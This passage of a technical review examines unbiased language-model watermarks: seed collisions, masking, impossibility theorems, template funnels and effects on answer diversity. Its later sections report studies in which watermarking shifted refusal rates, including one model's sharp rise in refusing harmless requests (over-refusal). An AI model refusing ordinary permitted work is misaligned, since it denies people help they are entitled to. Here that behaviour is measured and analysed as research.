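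Sander and colleagues say that the second key doubles the tolerance for repeats. The system uses one key the first time a window occurs and the other key the second time, so it needs to turn the watermark off only from the third time on. To do this, it must record which key it has used for each window. If it instead picks a key at random each time, it uses the same key for two occurrences of a window with probability $\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$, a formula that Guo and colleagues apply to pairs of responses. This probability is 82% at the default setting and can't go below 50%.

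The same expression determines how much detection weakens. The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it adds up the scores under both. According to Sander and colleagues' analysis, its signal is equivalent to that of $\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$ times as many tokens under a single key. The default setting therefore needs about 22% more text for the same confidence, and an even split between the keys needs twice as much.

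Random switching works much better against loops than one might expect from the 82% figure. In the soup example, two visits to the same window give the same word with probability $0.82+0.18\times 0.38$, or about 0.89. At that rate, the chance of a loop replaying 20 tokens in a row is about 9%. This fits the reasoning experiment, where 47.0% of TextSeal's solutions passed the filter, close to the 48.0% without a watermark.

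The authors left masking off in most of their tests, reasoning that windows of three or more tokens rarely repeat in practice. Milis and colleagues give the same reason for saying that masking changes little. They also say that masking gives TextSeal the single-response guarantee, which is true only of systems that turn masking on. Guo and colleagues report that the Gumbel-max watermark in vLLM, a widely used package for serving models, applies masking within each response.

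Sander and colleagues compared watermarking with and without masking on five benchmarks, using a 27-billion-parameter model. They ran each version with five keys, and the unwatermarked model with five ordinary seeds. Average accuracy always stayed within a percentage point of the unwatermarked model's. On three benchmarks, accuracy varied more between keys without masking. The standard deviation was 2.4 points without masking and 0.7 with it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems; 1.6 and 0.6 on the multiple-choice test MMLU; and 1.2 and 0.9 on the mathematics test AIME. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and on a second programming benchmark it was slightly larger with masking. Still, a larger spread without masking is what one would expect if repeated seeds make a response depend more heavily on the key.

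### Tables, code and long reasoning

Neither Sander and colleagues nor Milis and colleagues give a figure for how rare repeats are. Guo and colleagues count windows reused between responses, but only after excluding repeats within a response.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{20}$ different four-token windows, so windows would almost never repeat in random text. Repeats come from the structure of real text, so their rate must depend on what the model is writing. The main TextSeal tests used answers of up to 400 tokens to everyday questions. Structured output is a harder case because a table or a JSON file can repeat the same window many times within a single response. Guo and colleagues show that answer templates also make separate responses reach the same window just before the answer.

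For example, a model labels the risk of each of 50 log entries as "high" or "low", with a 0.1 probability of "high" for each entry. The same punctuation and field name come before every label and fill the window. The reference model marks about five entries as high on average, and marks none only 0.5% of the time. Gumbel-max without masking marks none for 90% of keys and all 50 for the other 10%. TextSeal at its default setting, without a record of windows, marks none for about 81% of keys.

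In a realistic file, the probabilities differ from entry to entry. Gumbel-max labels an entry "high" whenever its probability of "high" exceeds a cutoff. This cutoff is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and is the same for the whole file. Across keys, each entry is still labelled "high" with the right probability, but the number of high-risk entries in a single file can be far from the expected number.

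Much repetition does no harm. After a recurring piece of standard code, the next token is often nearly certain, so the seed makes almost no difference. Repetition does harm when a fixed phrase precedes an uncertain choice, such as a value in a table, a verdict or the next step after "Let me check this".

Response length also affects how often windows repeat. If any two positions in a response are equally likely to share a window, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the length. Going from 400 tokens to 8,192 would then produce about 420 times as many matching pairs, and a given position would be about 20 times as likely to repeat an earlier window. Repeats that are rare in a short answer could be common in a long chain of reasoning, which is where Sander and colleagues found the loops. A provider could measure the rate without the watermark key or the model by splitting a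 sample of its outputs into tokens and counting the repeated windows separately for chat, code, tables and reasoning.

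## One watermark key used for many responses

Most software discards the masking record when a response ends, but the provider keeps the key, so if a user sends the same prompt again, the second response begins with the same seeds as the first. Under Gumbel-max, the two responses are identical at least until a window repeats within the response and masking uses fresh random numbers.

Collisions can also occur between responses to different prompts. In vLLM's default watermark, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the window covers only the response, so it starts empty and the first token of every response uses the same seed, whatever the prompt. Suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of starting with "Sure" on each of 200 prompts, and otherwise starts with "Sorry". For 10% of keys, all 200 responses start with "Sure", and for the other 90% none do, even if each prompt is tested only once.

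### The supply of seeds

Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that collisions are inevitable because any method of computing seeds from one secret can produce only a limited number of them. If the seed depends on the last $n$ tokens, there are at most $|V|^n$ seeds, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If it depends on the token's position, the number of seeds equals the length of the longest response, which they put at between ten thousand and a million tokens. Some watermarks use a fixed list of seeds, which is shorter still. Once a provider has generated more tokens than there are seeds, at least one seed must have been used twice.

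In practice, repeated prompts and common phrases cause collisions between windows from the second response onwards. The counting argument is correct but weak for windows, because a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would need about 270,000 years to match the $10^{20}$ possible four-token windows.

The provider could use a new secret for every response, but then a detector would have to test each text against every secret. If one test wrongly flags ordinary text with probability $p_0$, the probability that at least one of $M$ independent tests does so is

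$$1-(1-p_0)^M.$$

For $p_0=0.01$, this is about 10% with ten secrets and 63% with a hundred. It approaches 100% as $M$ grows, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of secrets must be finite and collisions will occur.

This conclusion assumes that the detector's threshold stays the same, but a provider can raise it. With one secret, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a score 2.33 standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. With ten, according to Guo and colleagues, it requires 3.09. The same calculation gives about 5.6 for a million. A watermark's score, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length, so the detector needs about 1.8 times as much text with ten secrets and 5.8 times as much with a million. With a million secrets, it must also run a million tests on every text, which takes a lot of computation but isn't impossible. Wu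 and colleagues concede that their result might not apply to a method with an unlimited supply of seeds.

### Bias under a repeated seed

The *fixed-key bias* matters when a seed repeats. It is the total variation distance from the reference model under a single seed, averaged over seeds. For Gumbel-max it is $1-\sum_v p_v^2$, as in the soup example. A fraction $p_v$ of seeds make token $v$ certain, and each of these seeds has an overlap of $p_v$ with the reference model, so the average overlap is $\sum_v p_v^2$.

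The bias is larger when the model is more uncertain. It is $1-0.81-0.01=0.18$ when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $1-4\times 0.0625=0.75$ when four tokens are equally likely.

The table compares Gumbel-max with three other rules. Its last column gives the probability that two responses with the same seed both start with "Sure", when each should have a 10% chance of doing so. If the responses were independent, that probability would be 1%.

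| Sampling rule | Bias for 0.9 and 0.1 | Bias for four equal tokens | Both start with "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.18 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Permute-reweight | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2% |
| Beta-watermark, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.4% |
| Tournament with one round | 0.045 | 0.19 | 1.4% |

A one-round tournament always has exactly a quarter of the bias of Gumbel-max. With more rounds, its bias approaches that of Gumbel-max.

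The detector depends on these same departures from the reference model, so a watermark's strength trades off against its fixed-key bias. Wu and colleagues prove that this trade-off always holds.

The proof considers one token from each of two responses to the same prompt. Let $F_r(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ under seed $r$. The rule is unbiased, so $F_r(v)$ averages to $p_v$. If both responses use the same seed, they both produce $v$ with probability

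$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[F_r(v)^2\big]=p_v^2+\mathrm{Var}_r\big(F_r(v)\big).$$

The multi-response guarantee requires this to equal $p_v^2$, so the variance must be zero. The rule then gives $v$ the same probability under every seed, and there is nothing to detect. A watermark therefore can't have the multi-response guarantee if a repeated seed influences both draws.

The *beta-watermark*, which the same paper introduces, reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Permute-reweight discards the lower half of the shuffled interval, whereas the beta-watermark gives that half a total probability of $\beta$ and the upper half $1-\beta$. It is identical to permute-reweight at $\beta=0$, and there is no watermark at $\beta=0.5$. Because the two halves average to the original distribution, every departure from that distribution is exactly $1-2\beta$ times as large as under permute-reweight.

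Detection also weakens as $\beta$ increases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Wu and colleagues detected 94.7% of watermarked texts with $\beta=0$, 71.1% with $\beta=0.2$ and 40.7% with $\beta=0.3$.

### The UWBench theorem

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark called UWBench, proves a second impossibility result. (Yihan Wu is the first author of both papers.) No detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when users repeat a prompt under a fixed key. A watermark is "detectable" if some statistical test can distinguish watermarked responses from ordinary ones "for some keys".

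The proof has two steps. First, if a watermark is detectable, then with positive probability the key gives a response distribution $Q$ that differs from the reference distribution $P$. Second, this difference accumulates over repeated queries with the same key. The overlap $\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)Q(y)}$ is below 1 whenever $P$ and $Q$ differ. For $m$ independent responses, the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is at least $1-\left(\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)Q(y)}\right)^m$, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows.

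Suppose a key changes the probability of "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.2. The overlap is about 0.99 for one response, 0.36 for 100 and 0.006 for 500. After 500 responses, the distance is at least 0.99, so someone who knew both distributions could almost always tell which system had produced the responses.

The first step doesn't follow from the definition. If a watermark altered the text under only one key from a continuous range, a test could detect it "for some keys", but the probability of drawing that key would be zero. Real keys are finite strings of bits, so each has a positive but possibly negligible probability. The proof needs a definition that requires detection for a substantial share of keys. Any useful watermark meets that requirement, so the gap is easy to repair.

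The theorem's conclusion also depends on whether "preserve" refers to the distribution under one particular key or to the average over keys. Under one key, repetition is irrelevant, because a detectable watermark already changes the distribution of the first response. For the average over keys, which the multi-response guarantee uses, the UWBench proof is incomplete, since departures under different keys might cancel. The variance argument from the 2024 paper completes the proof by showing that departures don't cancel when responses share a key, even if there are only two responses.

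The proof assumes that the system draws each response independently once the key is fixed. A system that remembers earlier responses can watermark the first response and avoid reusing that response's seeds in the second. Its watermark is detectable, and its responses can still have the right joint distribution on average over keys. The theorem therefore holds for watermarks without memory, but its claim to cover every watermarking scheme is too broad.

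### Two experiments with repeated prompts

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested fixed keys on summarization and translation, using 1,000 prompts and generating 100 responses to each. For each prompt, they averaged a quality score over the 100 responses, with and without the watermark, and took the absolute difference between the two averages. They then averaged these differences over the prompts. Random sampling produces a difference even between two unwatermarked runs, so they used that difference as the baseline.

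On BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one, the baseline gap was 0.77 points. The gap was 5.64 points with Gumbel-max, 1.24 with permute-reweight and 0.86 with the beta-watermark at $\beta=0.3$. With one response per prompt, none of these unbiased watermarks showed a significant change in quality.

The Gumbel-max gap in the experiment comes almost entirely from a loss of variety. The average score of 100 independent responses varies only a tenth as much as the score of a single response. If Gumbel-max returns the same text 100 times, however, the average varies as much as a single score. The gap should then be about $\sqrt{1.01/0.02}\approx 7.1$ times the baseline, even if the watermark does not lower average quality. Across the experiment's five scores, the gap was 6.2 to 7.5 times the baseline.

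UWBench repeated this kind of test with 10 prompts and 1,000 responses to each, again using two unwatermarked runs as the baseline. It also included SynthID-Text and KGW, a deliberately biased watermark that adds an amount $\delta$ to the scores of a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary. A separate test used 1,000 prompts with one response each. The table shows BLEU for translation and perplexity for summarization. (Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model.)

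| System | BLEU, one response | BLEU gap, repeated prompts | Perplexity, one response | Perplexity gap, repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 20.17 | 0.12 | 6.39 | 0.18 |
| SynthID-Text | 20.41 | 2.53 | 6.37 | 0.83 |
| KGW, $\delta=1$ | 19.92 | 1.14 | 6.85 | 0.41 |
| KGW, $\delta=2$ | 17.94 | 2.00 | 8.37 | 1.94 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text and the stronger KGW are about equally detectable, with 97.3% and 96.6% of texts detected, respectively. On repeated prompts, SynthID-Text had the larger gap on three of the five scores and KGW on the other two. So an unbiased watermark can change the answers to a particular prompt as much as a biased one does.

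With one response per prompt, the stronger KGW lowered BLEU by 2.2 points and raised perplexity by 2.0. These changes are about as large as its gaps on repeated prompts, so KGW seems to shift scores in the same direction on most prompts. SynthID-Text, by contrast, barely changed either average. Its gaps on repeated prompts arise because some prompts happen to do better or worse under the key in use, and these differences cancel over many prompts.

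The test used only ten prompts, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Wu and colleagues derive a bound for UWBench on how large a gap chance alone could produce, but it is too loose to confirm a shift here. For scores between −1 and 1, a gap must exceed the baseline by about 0.067 to give 95% confidence. No watermark in the test reached that on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, so the evidence for a shift is the direct comparison with the baseline.

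The main text of UWBench doesn't specify whether SynthID-Text ran with masking. Masking across all 1,000 responses would have made them independent on average over keys, so the BLEU gap should have been close to the baseline. It was 21 times the baseline, so masking at that scale was almost certainly off. Masking within each response may have been on, but it doesn't prevent one response from reusing another's seeds.

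### Quality and diversity

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) explains the contrast between SynthID-Text and KGW by treating a watermark as the solution to an optimization problem. The watermark maximizes the detection scores of the chosen tokens while limiting how much it distorts the model's probabilities. This limit can apply under each seed separately or only on average over seeds.

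KGW is the best solution for its type of detector when KL divergence is limited under each seed. Gumbel-max is the best solution for its own way of scoring tokens when the average distortion must be zero. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that when only the average distortion is limited, the strongest watermark is always deterministic once the seed is fixed. A one-round tournament limits the distortion under each seed. SynthID-Text applies that limit to each round separately, so the total distortion can still become large.

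To measure diversity, they had an 8-billion-parameter model answer each of 100 questions 100 times, with 200 tokens per answer. They compared watermarks at a strength where the detector found 95% of watermarked texts with a false-positive rate of 1%. They measured repetition with self-BLEU, which counts how many short runs of tokens the answers to a question share.

At this fixed strength, watermarks with better text quality had less diversity. Gumbel-max and another watermark with a limit only on the average had the best quality but particularly repetitive answers. Watermarks with a limit for each seed kept more diversity but lost some quality. The authors again measured quality by perplexity, which can miss differences in content, but they found similar quality results using benchmark accuracy.

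Dathathri and colleagues reported that SynthID-Text preserves more variety between responses than Gumbel-max. Both methods used masking within each response, so the difference comes from the randomness that SynthID-Text's tournament retains under a fixed seed.

### Why templates undo the divergence

Guo and colleagues show that two responses often share seeds again after their wording diverges, because answers follow templates. With a four-token window, the responses stop sharing seeds after four different tokens, but they share one again when a template puts the same four tokens in both.

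Suppose a model answers a trivia question in JSON, with one field for its reasoning and one for the answer. Over ten responses, it may reason in ten different ways, but each time it then has to close the reasoning field, write the name of the answer field and open a quotation mark. These tokens are practically certain, and they fill the window, so the model samples the answer with the same seed in all ten responses.

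Guo and colleagues call such a fixed run of tokens a *template funnel*. Masking within each response has no effect on it, because the run occurs only once per response and its window is new each time. Adding random text to the prompt or generating the first few tokens without a watermark doesn't remove it either, because the seed depends only on the last few tokens of the response.

With vLLM's default watermark, a 7-billion-parameter model gave ten identical short answers to 99.9% of trivia questions, compared with 36% without a watermark. In JSON format, the rate was 99% with the watermark and 0% without it. On school mathematics problems, where the reasoning largely determines the answer, the watermarked rate was 8% in plain text and 23% in JSON.

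An optional vLLM setting turns off the watermark while the window still overlaps the prompt, which gives each response a random start. This brought the rate for short answers back to 36%. In JSON format, 91% of requests still returned ten identical responses, as one would expect if the responses diverge and then return to the same text.

To test the mechanism directly, the authors varied the length of the phrase that introduces the answer. They measured extra agreement on a scale where 0% means responses are as independent as they would be without a watermark and 100% means they always agree. With an eight-token window, a one-token phrase gave 9% extra agreement. Phrases of seven and ten tokens, long enough to fill the window, gave 19% and 15%. Even the one-token phrase gave some extra agreement because the responses often used similar wording just before it.

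Many applications sample ten responses, take the most common answer and use its share of the votes to estimate whether it is correct. Without a watermark, a correct answer to a short trivia question had a higher vote share than an incorrect one 83% of the time. With the default watermark, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

### Ways to separate the responses

Guo and colleagues give a formula for how much agreement each remedy leaves. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability of answer $a$, $\rho$ the probability that two responses reach the same new window before answering, and $\kappa$ the probability that they then use the same random numbers. If the answer is a single token chosen with Gumbel-max, the two responses agree with probability

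$$\sum_a\pi_a^2+\rho\,\kappa\Big(1-\sum_a\pi_a^2\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the fixed-key bias from the 2024 paper. The variance of an answer's vote share among $K$ responses also grows by a factor of $1+(K-1)\rho\kappa$.

With one key, $\kappa=1$. If the responses always meet at the same window, ten of them give only as much information about the vote share as one. TextSeal's two keys give $\kappa=0.82$ at the default setting, so ten responses are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Switching evenly between the keys raises this to 1.8. Choosing each response's key at random from a pool of 16 gives $\kappa=1/16$, so ten responses are worth about 6.4 independent ones.

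Using a different key for each response in a request makes $\kappa$ zero, but the detector then has to test all the keys. (Several keys don't always serve this purpose. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*, apply several keys in succession at every token to strengthen the signal, and every response can still reuse the same set.)

Masking can also cover several responses. Hu and colleagues do this within a batch by recording used windows, and Guo and colleagues do it across all responses to one request. Only the first response to reach a window uses the watermark there, so the multi-response guarantee holds within the request.

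Deployed systems generally don't mask across responses. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports that the default version of SynthID-Text masks only within each response, and that a longer memory may weaken the watermark and require more computation. Guo and colleagues measured this weakening on mathematics problems in JSON format. With ten responses per request and four-token windows, only 53% of the positions that the detector scored still carried the watermark.

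Their own method, SOLO, keeps the shared record but changes the window so that different responses produce the same seed less often. The seed depends on the last two tokens and on two earlier tokens, called *anchors*. One anchor comes from the ten tokens just before the last two, and the other from the twenty before those ten. Responses that reach the same template after different reasoning usually have different anchors, so each can carry the watermark in the template.

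SOLO gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed number and uses the token with the lowest number in each stretch as the anchor. The same token often remains the lowest as the stretch moves along the text, whereas an anchor at a fixed distance would change at many positions whenever someone inserted a word. A single insertion or deletion spoiled 5.9 positions on average, compared with 4.4 for ordinary four-token windows. The share of watermarked positions rose from 53% to 68%.

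The comparison of methods covered 26 combinations of model, task and answer format, each with ten responses per request and masking within each response. A method passed if majority voting stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its unwatermarked accuracy and vote shares remained about as informative as without a watermark. The middle columns below are averages over five models on trivia questions. The last column gives detection for one model on the mathematics problems in JSON format, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

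| Method | Combinations passed | Extra agreement | Change in majority-vote accuracy (points) | Responses detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 1 of 26 | 85% | −6.1 | 51.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 1 of 26 | 44% | −3.7 | 42.1% |
| Random choice from 16 keys | 16 of 26 | 5% | −1.6 | 29.1% |
| A different key for each response | 23 of 26 | 0% | −0.7 | 33.1% |
| Shared record, four-token windows | 24 of 26 | 0% | −0.3 | 28.6% |
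| SOLO | 26 of 26 | 0% | −0.2 | 37.1% |

The last three methods make the responses exactly independent in theory, and Guo and colleagues attribute their few failures to sampling noise. But their detection rates differed. SOLO detected significantly more responses than separate keys did in 21 combinations, and more than the ordinary shared record in 20. Its detection rate was still well below the single key's in the example above, and ranged from 9% to 82% across the combinations.

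SynthID-Text preserves more independence than Gumbel-max but still leaves nearly half of the possible extra agreement. This test used masking within each response, so it confirms that such masking isn't enough to prevent the extra agreement.

SOLO guarantees independent responses only within a single request, so a user who sends the same prompt ten times gets responses that share seeds. A permanent record of used windows, kept across all users, would solve this, but every server would need access to it. Each window could also carry the watermark only once, so common phrases would gradually lose it. Eventually, the watermark would be detectable mainly in unusual passages.

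### Watermarks that no efficient observer can detect

In 2023, the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir instead required that no efficient observer without the key be able to distinguish watermarked responses from ordinary ones, even after many queries. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, call this *cryptographic undetectability* and contrast it with the weaker single-response guarantee.

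The scheme samples the beginning of each response with ordinary random numbers. Once this prefix contains enough randomness, the scheme uses it together with the key to compute the seeds for the rest. Two responses share seeds only if they have the same prefix. If the prefix contains 128 bits of randomness, the probability of any such match among a billion responses is less than one in $10^{20}$. The detector needs only one key because it can read the prefix from the text.

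This means the argument about a limited supply of seeds doesn't apply to the scheme. The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues lists it among the watermarks that compute seeds from token positions, and so counts it as lacking the multi-response guarantee, but that description omits the prefix. The paper's impossibility proof relies on a collision, which almost never occurs in this scheme.

The UWBench theorem applies to responses under a fixed key, but it does not contradict cryptographic undetectability, which only rules out detection by observers who have neither the key nor unlimited computing power. Under any particular key, watermarked responses have a different distribution from unwatermarked ones, which is why the keyholder can detect them. An observer with unlimited computing power could also detect them by trying every key.

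Ordinary pseudorandom generators have the same property. If a generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits, it can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so its output's total variation distance from truly random bits is almost 1. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no feasible test can distinguish its output from truly random bits without the seed.

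For model evaluation, this guarantee is in one respect stronger than one that holds only on average over keys. If a benchmark gave noticeably different results under a substantial share of keys, running it would be an efficient way to detect the watermark without the key, which the guarantee rules out. Yossef and colleagues write that "no benchmark may show any degradation". The argument also covers refusal rates and repeated prompts, as long as the test is feasible to run and doesn't use the key.

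SynthID-Text has no such protection by default. ETH SRI Lab built a test that detects the watermark without the key. The test relies on the watermark affecting the next token in the same way whenever the preceding tokens are the same. The default vLLM watermark also shares seeds between responses, and Guo and colleagues note that its random number generator isn't cryptographic.

The cryptographic scheme has two practical drawbacks. Short or predictable answers may never contain enough randomness for a prefix, in which case they carry no watermark. Editing the prefix also changes all the seeds that depend on it. Guo and colleagues tested a variant of the shared record that computes seeds from prefixes in this way. A single insertion or deletion spoiled 76 positions on average. After random insertions and deletions affecting 10% of the tokens, the detector found only 2.6% of the responses,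 compared with 17.6% for SOLO.

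## Whether unbiased watermarks change refusals and truthfulness

An unbiased watermark with the single-response guarantee should leave a model's refusal rate unchanged when averaged over keys. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) nevertheless reports large changes under Gumbel-max watermarking. One model refused far more harmless requests, while another refused fewer and gave more unsafe answers.

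### Seven models under two watermarks

The study compares ordinary sampling with Gumbel-max and the biased watermark KGW. KGW was set to add 2 to the scores of a pseudorandom quarter of the vocabulary at each step, which multiplies a favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 7.4. The main tests used Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B at temperature 1. Further tests used three models with 14 to 27 billion parameters.

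To test truthfulness, the models answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 5. To test safety, they responded to 3,819 prompts from five collections of harmful requests and attacks. A judge using a prompt from the safety classifier Llama Guard labelled each response safe or unsafe, with refusals counting as safe. A third test measured *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, using 680 requests that only look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

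Phi-3-Mini's over-refusal rose by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel-max. It also gave fewer unsafe answers, which the paper attributes to general caution rather than better recognition of harm. Qwen2-7B's over-refusal fell by 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel-max, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Over-refusal hardly changed in LLaMA and Mistral, but both gave more unsafe answers. All three larger models also gave more unsafe answers. Truthfulness fell in the four smaller models, more with KGW than with Gumbel-max. Among the larger models, it fell substantially only in Mistral-Small-24B.

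The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. An appendix lists Phi-3-Mini's baseline over-refusal as about 100, presumably a count out of 680, or 15%. From that baseline, a rise of 43.5 percentage points would mean about 296 more refusals and a rate of 58%, while a relative rise of 43.5% would mean about 44 more and a rate of 21%. Percentage points seem more likely, because the paper calls the increase dramatic and gives the figures as changes in rates.

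Ordinary sampling noise is unlikely to explain the Gumbel-max results in either model. If responses are independent, the difference between two runs has a standard error of at most 2.7 percentage points for over-refusal and 1.1 for unsafe answers. Even the smaller reading of Phi-3-Mini's rise is about three standard errors.

### Possible causes

KGW's effects are expected, because it changes the next-token probabilities even on average. For Gumbel-max, either the single-response guarantee failed or the key happened to give unusual results. The paper doesn't report the number of keys or the window length, even in its appendices. It also has no second unwatermarked run to show how much the results vary by chance, and it doesn't mention masking.

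A single key does little harm to such a test unless different prompts share seeds. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. If these tokens fill the window, the first token of every response uses the same seed, as it does in vLLM's default watermark. The first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal or an answer, so that one seed could shift the whole test's result.

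Suppose Phi-3-Mini's first token decides whether it refuses, and that the refusal probability is 0.25 for 400 of the 680 requests and zero for the other 280. The reference model then refuses 100 requests on average, which matches the reported baseline. If Gumbel-max uses the same seed for every request, the watermarked model refuses all 400 under a quarter of keys and none under the rest. The average over keys is still 100, but a tester using one of the keys that produce refusals sees the refusal rate rise by 44 percentage points.

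In this deliberately extreme example, the refusal rate has a standard error of about 25 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for independent draws. The average over keys must stay at 100 refusals, so at most a quarter of keys could produce 400 or more. That share would usually be smaller if the refusal probabilities were more varied.

The same first seed would also apply to harmful prompts, so over-refusal and unsafe answers would tend to move in opposite directions, as they did in Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B. But a real change in caution would produce the same pattern.

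Shared seeds explain less well why truthfulness fell in all four smaller models and unsafe answers rose in six of the seven, because the chance effects of a key should help some models and harm others. Model families with a common vocabulary are an exception, since the same key gives the same tokens the same random numbers. Verma and colleagues found that Gumbel-max increased unsafe answers more in larger models in the Qwen2.5 family. A single key could have affected the whole family in the same direction, so these results aren't independent confirmations.

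If the study didn't use masking, loops could have lowered truthfulness in every model, even when results are averaged over keys. Loops are a poor explanation for the change in refusals, because a model usually refuses before it could start repeating itself.

A software fault could also produce a consistent change. The study includes a modified version of Gumbel-max, discussed below, that is no longer unbiased, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to any results in the main comparison that came from it. The paper calls the watermark in that comparison distortion-free, which suggests the standard version.

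The authors' explanation is that unbiased watermarks "constrain sampling randomness, thereby altering the realized generation trajectory". But changing the seed in ordinary sampling also alters the trajectory. If whole responses keep their reference probabilities, then on average over keys, as many responses should change from answering to refusing as from refusing to answering. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026) similarly argues that preserving next-token probabilities doesn't guarantee factual consistency. Its examples are watermarked outputs that differ in meaning from unwatermarked ones, but two ordinary samples can also differ in meaning.

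Verma and colleagues also suggest that, in some models, KGW's favoured group is more likely to leave out the tokens needed for a refusal. Because the groups are pseudorandom, this can be true under one key but not on average over keys.

Shared seeds under one key seem the most likely explanation for the large changes in refusals. Loops or a software problem would better explain the more uniform fall in truthfulness. The paper gives too little detail about its setup to confirm either explanation.

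### User ratings and benchmark scores

Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses with and without SynthID-Text and found no loss of quality. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran this comparison itself and published only aggregate results.

Twenty million responses give a precise estimate of average satisfaction, but harmful requests are too rare to affect it much. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a watermark raises the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 2% to 6%. Only 800 more of the 20 million responses would be harmful, and the users who asked for them might even rate them highly. A model that changed as Qwen2-7B did, refusing fewer harmless requests and fewer harmful ones, could receive better ratings while becoming less safe.

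Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal on 12 benchmarks with a 27-billion-parameter model. At temperature 0.6, average accuracy was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At temperature 1, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without.

One benchmark, HumanEval, initially showed a drop at temperature 0.6, from 97.0% without the watermark to 93.3% with it. Every program that failed only with the watermark had omitted the same kind of import line, which loads a definition the program needs. A seed shared by many answers at the point where the code begins would explain the repeated omission, although this was not tested. The drop did not persist in the five-key comparison described earlier, where the averages were 97.6% with the watermark and 97.1% without.

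They also had people compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, with three raters per pair. By majority vote, raters preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unwatermarked one in 620, with no clear preference in the other 4,737. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, which rules out a large effect on how people judge ordinary answers.

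The same 6,000 pairs are also a limited test of refusals. In 21 pairs, only the watermarked model refused, and in 15, only the unwatermarked model did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were ordinary questions with refusal rates below 1%. When a model is almost certain to answer, hardly any seed will make it refuse, so the result is little evidence about borderline requests. The test also used one fixed key.

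Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They included a control that the study by Verma and colleagues lacks, a second unwatermarked run with a different seed. On 500 open-ended questions, the watermark affected the answers no more than a new seed did. On 364 programming problems, the watermark lowered Llama's success rate by 3.1 percentage points, while a new seed caused no comparable change. Gemma's success rate did not fall.

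Their study can't detect changes in refusals, because they excluded any question that a model refused in any of the three runs. Accuracy benchmarks can also miss changes in safety, because they seldom include harmful requests.

### Factual errors with the answer in the prompt

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test of truthfulness. The researchers gave each model a passage, asked for facts from it, and compared 1,000 pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked answers per condition. At a watermark strength where the detector found 90% of watermarked texts, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points with KGW, 3.7 with Gumbel-max and 2.7 with a version of SynthID-Text. Two other models showed similar drops.

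In a separate comparison, the share of right answers fell by 3.9 points with TextSeal, as 7.7% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right. Two runs without the watermark would also differ in both directions, but the changes should roughly balance. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the net change is about 1.1 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

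The paper proposes that watermarking changes the early wording of an answer, which then leads the model to pay less attention to the relevant facts. It reports that attention to those facts fell as the watermark became easier to detect, even with unbiased methods. But the single-response guarantee also covers early wording, so a watermark that has it shouldn't lower attention on average over keys. If the effect persists across keys, the guarantee must have failed.

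For Gumbel-max on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the drop in accuracy grew with watermark strength, from 0.6 points at 50% detection to 5.5 at 98%. It isn't clear what Ye and colleagues changed to strengthen the watermark, because standard Gumbel-max has no strength setting, as Verma and colleagues note. Testers can strengthen it only indirectly, for example by raising the temperature. Ye and colleagues also don't report an average over many keys or a second unwatermarked run, so their result doesn't show that an exactly unbiased watermark makes models less truthful.

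### Alignment Resampling

Verma and colleagues propose *Alignment Resampling* to repair the damage they measured. The system generates several watermarked responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) and returns the highest-scoring one.

With four candidates, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unwatermarked level in nearly every model. Unsafe answers and over-refusals generally fell. A different reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini's over-refusal with KGW became slightly worse. Most detection error rates changed by less than a percentage point. Choosing the response with the lowest perplexity worked poorly, because fluent text can still be unsafe or false.

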